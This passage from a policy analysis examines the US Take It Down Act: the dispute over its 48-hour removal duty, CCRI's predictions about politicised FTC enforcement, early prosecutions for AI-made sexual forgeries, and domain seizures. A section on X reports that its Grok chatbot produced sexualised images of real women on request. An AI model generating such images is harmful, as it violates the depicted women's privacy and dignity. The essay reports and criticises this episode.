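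Voluntary removal had also failed many victims. NCOSE (2024) described getting images taken down as "an uphill battle", and Pallone told the House that some platforms had promised to act but victims still struggled. In the Texas case that prompted the bill, Snapchat acted quickly once a senator called, but the victims had no legal way to make it act.

These are strong reasons to have a removal duty but weaker reasons to have this one, because a victim would get her image removed just as fast if the Act excluded matters of public concern and punished people who lied. The supporters' best answer to CCRI is about timing. Nina Jankowicz, a disinformation researcher who had found deepfakes of herself, told Williams that the young women facing this abuse "couldn't wait another moment".

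### What each side would do instead

The supporting groups would keep the duty, while CDT wants a narrower one. Branum called the ability to demand removal "extraordinarily powerful" and thought Congress could have written a version that respected both the Constitution and privacy. With the bill about to become law, she hoped to persuade the FTC and the courts to interpret it that way. Interpretation could help with encryption and with what counts as reasonable compliance, but a penalty for false reports would require an amendment.

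Public Knowledge, a digital rights group that signed the joint letter, said that Congress had got the law only "half right". It wants Congress to add the DEFIANCE Act, which would give victims a clear federal right to sue over forgeries. It opposes the NO FAKES Act, a proposal on the use of people's likenesses that the group says would create an even broader removal system. Branum similarly feared that Congress would copy the 48-hour model for much more contested material. EFF would rather governments enforce and improve existing laws.

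Franks would drop the duty. She hoped technology companies would ask a court to block it, and she called debates over how many hours a platform should have "an exercise in futility". She wants Congress to change Section 230 instead, so that platforms have more legal responsibility for the abuse they host. According to Broadband Breakfast, Representative Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered parts of his Intimate Privacy Protection Act as an amendment in committee, withdrew it, and also urged both parties to reform Section 230.

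Unlike the removal duty, that reform would let victims sue a site that built its business on their images, which would give it a reason to stop collecting them. A judge would also hear both sides before deciding whether an image was unlawful. But a platform that fears lawsuits has much the same reason to delete doubtful posts as one that fears the FTC. Victims would also need the money and willingness to sue, and a lawsuit could take years to remove a single image. Franks's alternative is therefore better suited to dealing with sites that profit from abuse than to getting an image removed quickly.

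## Prosecutions and FTC enforcement compared with CCRI's predictions

CCRI's predictions about the FTC are still untested, because the agency does not appear to have brought a case against any platform. By early December 2026 it had sent letters, opened a complaint site and told victims how to use it. Federal prosecutors have done more to enforce the criminal provisions that CCRI supports. They have convicted one man, charged at least two others and seized two website domains.

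### What CCRI expected from the FTC

CCRI expected politics to decide which platforms the FTC pursued. Feiner (2026) interviewed Franks for *America's dangerous, messy deepfakes crackdown is here* as the removal duty took effect. Franks thought the worst outcome would be a law that was "a paper tiger against the companies that are doing the worst" and a way to punish unpopular ones. Feiner gave Wikipedia as an example of a site the administration might target.

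Franks's evidence that the administration would use the law "to settle personal scores" included a remark by President Trump. In a speech to Congress in March 2025, he said he looked forward to signing the bill and added, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too if you don't mind". He explained that nobody was treated worse online than he was, according to the fuller quotation in Boing Boing's *Congress passes non-consensual image ban* (2025).

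Trump's remark is suggestive because he wrongly described the Act as a remedy for being treated badly. But it is weak evidence, because a president who reported a sexual deepfake of himself would be using the Act properly, and the Act gives him no right to remove an insult or an unflattering news story.

The state of the FTC gave CCRI a better reason to worry. In March 2025, Trump fired the agency's two Democratic commissioners, despite a 1935 Supreme Court precedent protecting commissioners from dismissal without cause. A federal district court ruled in July that firing one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, was illegal. In September the Supreme Court let Trump keep her out of office while it considered the case, and it heard arguments in December. The dismissals removed the two people best placed to object from inside the agency if it enforced the Act selectively. Public Knowledge worried about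 the FTC's capacity as well as its independence.

CCRI was especially concerned about the FTC's new power over nonprofit platforms, which include Wikipedia's host. *Why a new anti-revenge porn law has free speech experts alarmed* quotes a CCRI statement that called this power "troubling on its face", and more so because the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had promised to punish platforms on ideological grounds. The change has an innocent reason, since an intimate image harms the victim just as much on a nonprofit's site, and the power is a risk only if the FTC abuses it.

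Franks also feared that the FTC would use the Act as a pretext to suppress consensual sexual material, or educational material for children exploring their gender or sexual orientation. Most of that educational material contains no intimate images of identifiable people, so the Act does not cover it. Franks answered that platforms would understand what the FTC wanted suppressed even if a court eventually ruled against the agency.

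Techdirt reported that the FTC sued a transgender health nonprofit in June 2026, a month after a federal court found that the agency's investigation of the group violated the First Amendment. Techdirt, a fierce critic of Ferguson, called the suit baseless. The case concerns the group's own speech, not a failure to remove images, so it supports Franks's view of the agency but doesn't show that the agency has misused the Take It Down Act.

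Finally, Franks predicted that victims would get little more than false hope. Technology companies usually fight new regulation, and she suspected that they accepted this law because they knew the government would never use it against them. Their own statements suggest a simpler reason, that they already did most of what the law requires. Meta told Feiner that it had already complied for several months, and Snap said that the law matched its existing work.

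That explanation fits X less well. X also backed the Act, although it had let sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift spread in 2024. Its then chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, attended the signing ceremony, where Trump praised her for "doing a great job". Franks called this praise "the opposite of what is true". At the time, Trump's administration employed X's owner, Elon Musk.

### The Ohio case

James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, was the first person convicted under the Act. He harassed at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. He used AI to make a video showing one woman having sex with her father and sent it to her co-workers. He threatened to circulate fakes of several women unless their mothers sent him nude photos. He also put the faces of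 local boys onto other bodies to produce videos of child sexual abuse.

Strahler pleaded guilty on 7 April 2026, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison on 8 September. Very little of that sentence can have come from the Take It Down Act. The indictment contained four counts, which Beck, in *Fake Images and Real Victims*, lists as:

- one count of publishing digital forgeries, under the Act's offence for adult victims;
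- two counts of cyberstalking;
- one count of producing obscene images of child sexual abuse.

The forgery charge carries at most two years, so at least 13 of the 15 years came from the other charges. It also covered only the last few weeks of his campaign, because publishing a forgery was not a federal crime before 19 May 2025.

The case still gives CCRI some support. Local police had arrested Strahler early in 2025 and a court had ordered him to stay away from one victim, but he carried on. Cole (2026) pointed out in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that Ohio had no law specifically on deepfakes. The federal offence therefore filled a gap, though the cyberstalking charges could have put him in prison without it.

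Strahler sent some fakes privately but also posted images on a public website. Because he pleaded guilty, no court had to decide whether sending a message to a co-worker counts as publishing under the Act.

### Later charges and seizures

Two cases in New York are a better test of the Act. On 20 May 2026 prosecutors in Brooklyn announced charges against Cornelius Shannon, 51, of New Jersey, and Arturo Hernandez, 20, of Texas. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* gives the allegations:

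| | Shannon | Hernandez |
|---|---|---|
| Albums of deepfake pornography | At least 360 | About 113 |
| Women depicted | About 90 | About 50 |
| Who they were | Included politicians and entertainers | Public figures and private women |
| Maximum sentence | 2 years | 2 years |

Neither man has been convicted on these charges. Prosecutors accuse them only of posting the images, not of stalking the women or demanding anything from them. CCRI had long argued that harassment laws miss this kind of offender, and both men are charged only under the Act. By contrast, a grand jury in June charged a 21-year-old New Yorker only with cyberstalking over AI-generated nudes, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *New York man faces federal cyberstalking charge after posting AI-generated nude images* (2026).

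Hernandez may have a defence based on the Act's definition of a forgery, which covers only fakes that could pass for authentic. Some of his albums allegedly contained ordinary pictures that changed into nude or sexual ones, and a video that shows a woman's graduation photo turning into pornography arguably reveals that it is fake. If a court accepted that defence, publishers could avoid liability under the Act by showing the original photo first.

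In June 2026 the government also seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which had published hundreds of thousands of fake sexual images of famous women. A federal judge had already found probable cause that the sites were being used to break the Act, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. French police arrested a man in Nice on French charges.

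These seizures matter to CCRI's wider argument because they removed images through the part of the Act that CCRI supports. No victim had to send a request, and a judge reviewed the evidence beforehand. But seizure is suited to shutting down a site devoted to abuse, not to removing one illegal picture from Facebook, and an operator can sometimes reopen the site under another name.

Miers was alarmed when Ferguson welcomed the prospect of enforcing the Act with the Department of Homeland Security, because she feared the Act would be used politically. The department helped carry out the June seizures, but these were aimed at an obvious target and show no sign of political use.

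In October, prosecutors in Virginia seized two more domains, belonging to a site that sold hacked intimate images of women and girls. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites* (2026), does not mention the Take It Down Act. All three known defendants under the Act were charged over forgeries. Prosecutors do not appear to have used the Act's offence for real images, the one closest to the law Franks first drafted in 2013.

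### What the FTC has done

The FTC's public record on the removal duty consists of warnings and advice:

- **Early to mid-May 2026.** Ferguson wrote to 15 companies, which Feiner lists. Seven run social or messaging services (Meta, TikTok, Snapchat, Reddit, Pinterest, Discord and X) and two run dating apps (Match Group and Bumble). The others were Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, the photo-hosting company SmugMug and the blogging company Automattic. He reminded them of the deadline and of penalties above $53,000 per violation.
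- **19 May.** The removal duty took effect. The FTC opened TakeItDown.ftc.gov for complaints about platforms and said it would enforce the Act "vigorously", according to Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act’s Notice and Removal Requirements Enter into Effect* (2026).
- **20 May.** Newsroom America reported that the agency had sent warning letters to a dozen websites. These may include the "nudifying apps", which use AI to undress people in photos, that NCOSE's *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* says received letters.
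- **23 September.** The agency published FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), a guide for people whose requests a platform had ignored for 48 hours.

X's presence on the May list does not show even-handed enforcement, because sending a letter takes the agency almost no effort and does not commit it to anything. The list omits both Wikipedia, which CCRI thought the FTC might target, and Truth Social, Trump's own network. It appears to be a selection of large companies, so neither omission is strong evidence of whether the FTC enforces the law selectively.

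The FTC does not appear to have announced an investigation, fine or lawsuit under the removal duty, though it could be investigating privately. It also does not appear to have published how many complaints it has received. Platforms do not appear to have published figures for removals under the Act, and nobody seems to have documented a campaign of false reports. Without those figures, it is impossible to tell whether the "sea of false reports" that CCRI predicted has occurred.

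No platform appears to have challenged the duty in court either, although Franks hoped one would. The largest companies supported the law, and a small forum may not be able to afford a constitutional challenge unless the FTC brings a case against it first.

### Grok as a test case

X is the obvious place to look for favouritism because of its built-in chatbot, Grok, made by Musk's company xAI. Around the start of 2026, users asked Grok to undress women in photographs, often by replying to the women's own posts. Feiner cites a New York Times analysis finding at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Musk joined in by having Grok put him in a bikini, according to Techdirt.

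Winters (2026), writing for the Consumer Federation of America, urged regulators to open public investigations. A group of state attorneys general demanded lasting safeguards and asked xAI to honour removal requests before the law required it. The D.C. Attorney General's office acknowledged in *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood* that xAI's first measures seemed to have reduced the number of images.

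Many of these images probably fall outside the Act. Its definition of an intimate visual depiction turns on what the picture shows, not on how degrading it is. For a realistic picture of a recognisable woman, the results are roughly as follows:

| What Grok produced | Intimate visual depiction? |
|---|---|
| The woman in a bikini or underwear | No |
| The woman in see-through clothing | Unclear, because the definition refers to "uncovered" body parts |
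| The woman nude | Yes |
| The woman clothed, with sexual fluids on her body | Yes |
| The woman engaged in a sexual act | Yes |

If someone uses Grok to alter a woman's photo so that she appears in a bikini, she has no right to have the image removed under the Act, however vigorously the FTC enforces it. This gap results from the definition that CCRI's allies in Congress borrowed from the 2022 statute, not from politics.

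If a qualifying nude picture appears publicly on X and the woman it depicts sends a valid request, X has to remove it, whether a user or Grok posted it. But if users had Grok make 50 different versions, she might need to report each one, because they would not be identical copies.

Criminal liability is harder to assign, because the Act punishes someone who "knowingly" publishes an image and does not punish making one:

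- If a man generates a nude image privately and posts it himself, he is the publisher.
- If he generates it and keeps it, nobody has published it and the Act's crime does not apply. Feiner notes that the removal duty may not apply either.
- If he asks for it in a public reply and Grok's account posts it, he could argue that Grok published it. A prosecutor could answer that he knew his request would put the image on a public page.

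Charging xAI in the last case would be harder. Section 230 does not block federal criminal charges, but the company could argue that no employee knew of the specific image. Prosecutors might reply that xAI knew from news reports what Grok was doing and left it running. No court appears to have decided whether such general knowledge is enough.

Given these doubts, the lack of a federal case against xAI is poor evidence of favouritism. The worst of the episode also came months before the removal duty began, so the FTC could not yet enforce it against X. How the agency has handled complaints about X since May would be better evidence, but it has not published that information.

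Most of the known legal action over Grok has come from elsewhere. Fortune's *They created AI nudes that got millions of views online* (2026) reported that three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI. According to Techdirt, in July xAI sued one of its users over abusive images and asked a court to block a Minnesota law against nudification tools.

### Suing without the FTC

The DEFIANCE Act would give victims a clear federal right to sue over sexual forgeries, so they would depend less on the FTC. Truthdig's *Legal Loopholes and Embrace of AI* reported that the Senate had passed the bill, but it does not appear to have become law. Omny Miranda Martone of the Sexual Violence Prevention Association became a target of deepfake pornography after promoting it.

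A right to sue would address CCRI's fear of selective enforcement better than any change to the FTC's instructions, because victims would not need the government's permission to act. It would mainly help against the individual who made or shared the fake. Franks's preferred reform of Section 230 is aimed at the platforms. She was still speaking publicly about Section 230 in May 2026, when The Politic, a Yale student magazine, quoted her, according to GW Law's *Undressed by Algorithm* (2026). CCRI does not appear to have published a fuller assessment of the Act since the removal duty began.

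### How the predictions stand

| CCRI's prediction | Status in December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The FTC will spare platforms close to the administration | Untested | No known FTC case against any platform, friendly or not |
| It will pursue disfavoured platforms such as Wikipedia | Untested | No known action against Wikipedia |
| It will abuse its power over nonprofits | Untested | No known use of that power under the Act |
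| It will target lawful LGBTQ or educational material | Untested | The suit against the transgender health group does not rest on the removal duty |
| False reports will overwhelm platforms | Untested | No published figures |
| Victims will get false hope | Untested for removals | Prosecutions have helped some victims, but CCRI always supported the crimes |

The FTC could settle much of this by publishing complaints and outcomes for each platform. Suppose it received 600 credible complaints about X and 10 about Wikipedia, then sued only Wikipedia. CCRI's prediction would look right unless the agency could show that the two sites had responded very differently. If it sued X, the prediction would look wrong, at least for the platform CCRI had most reason to suspect. A long period without lawsuits would be harder to interpret, since platforms might be complying or the FTC might be ignoring complaints.
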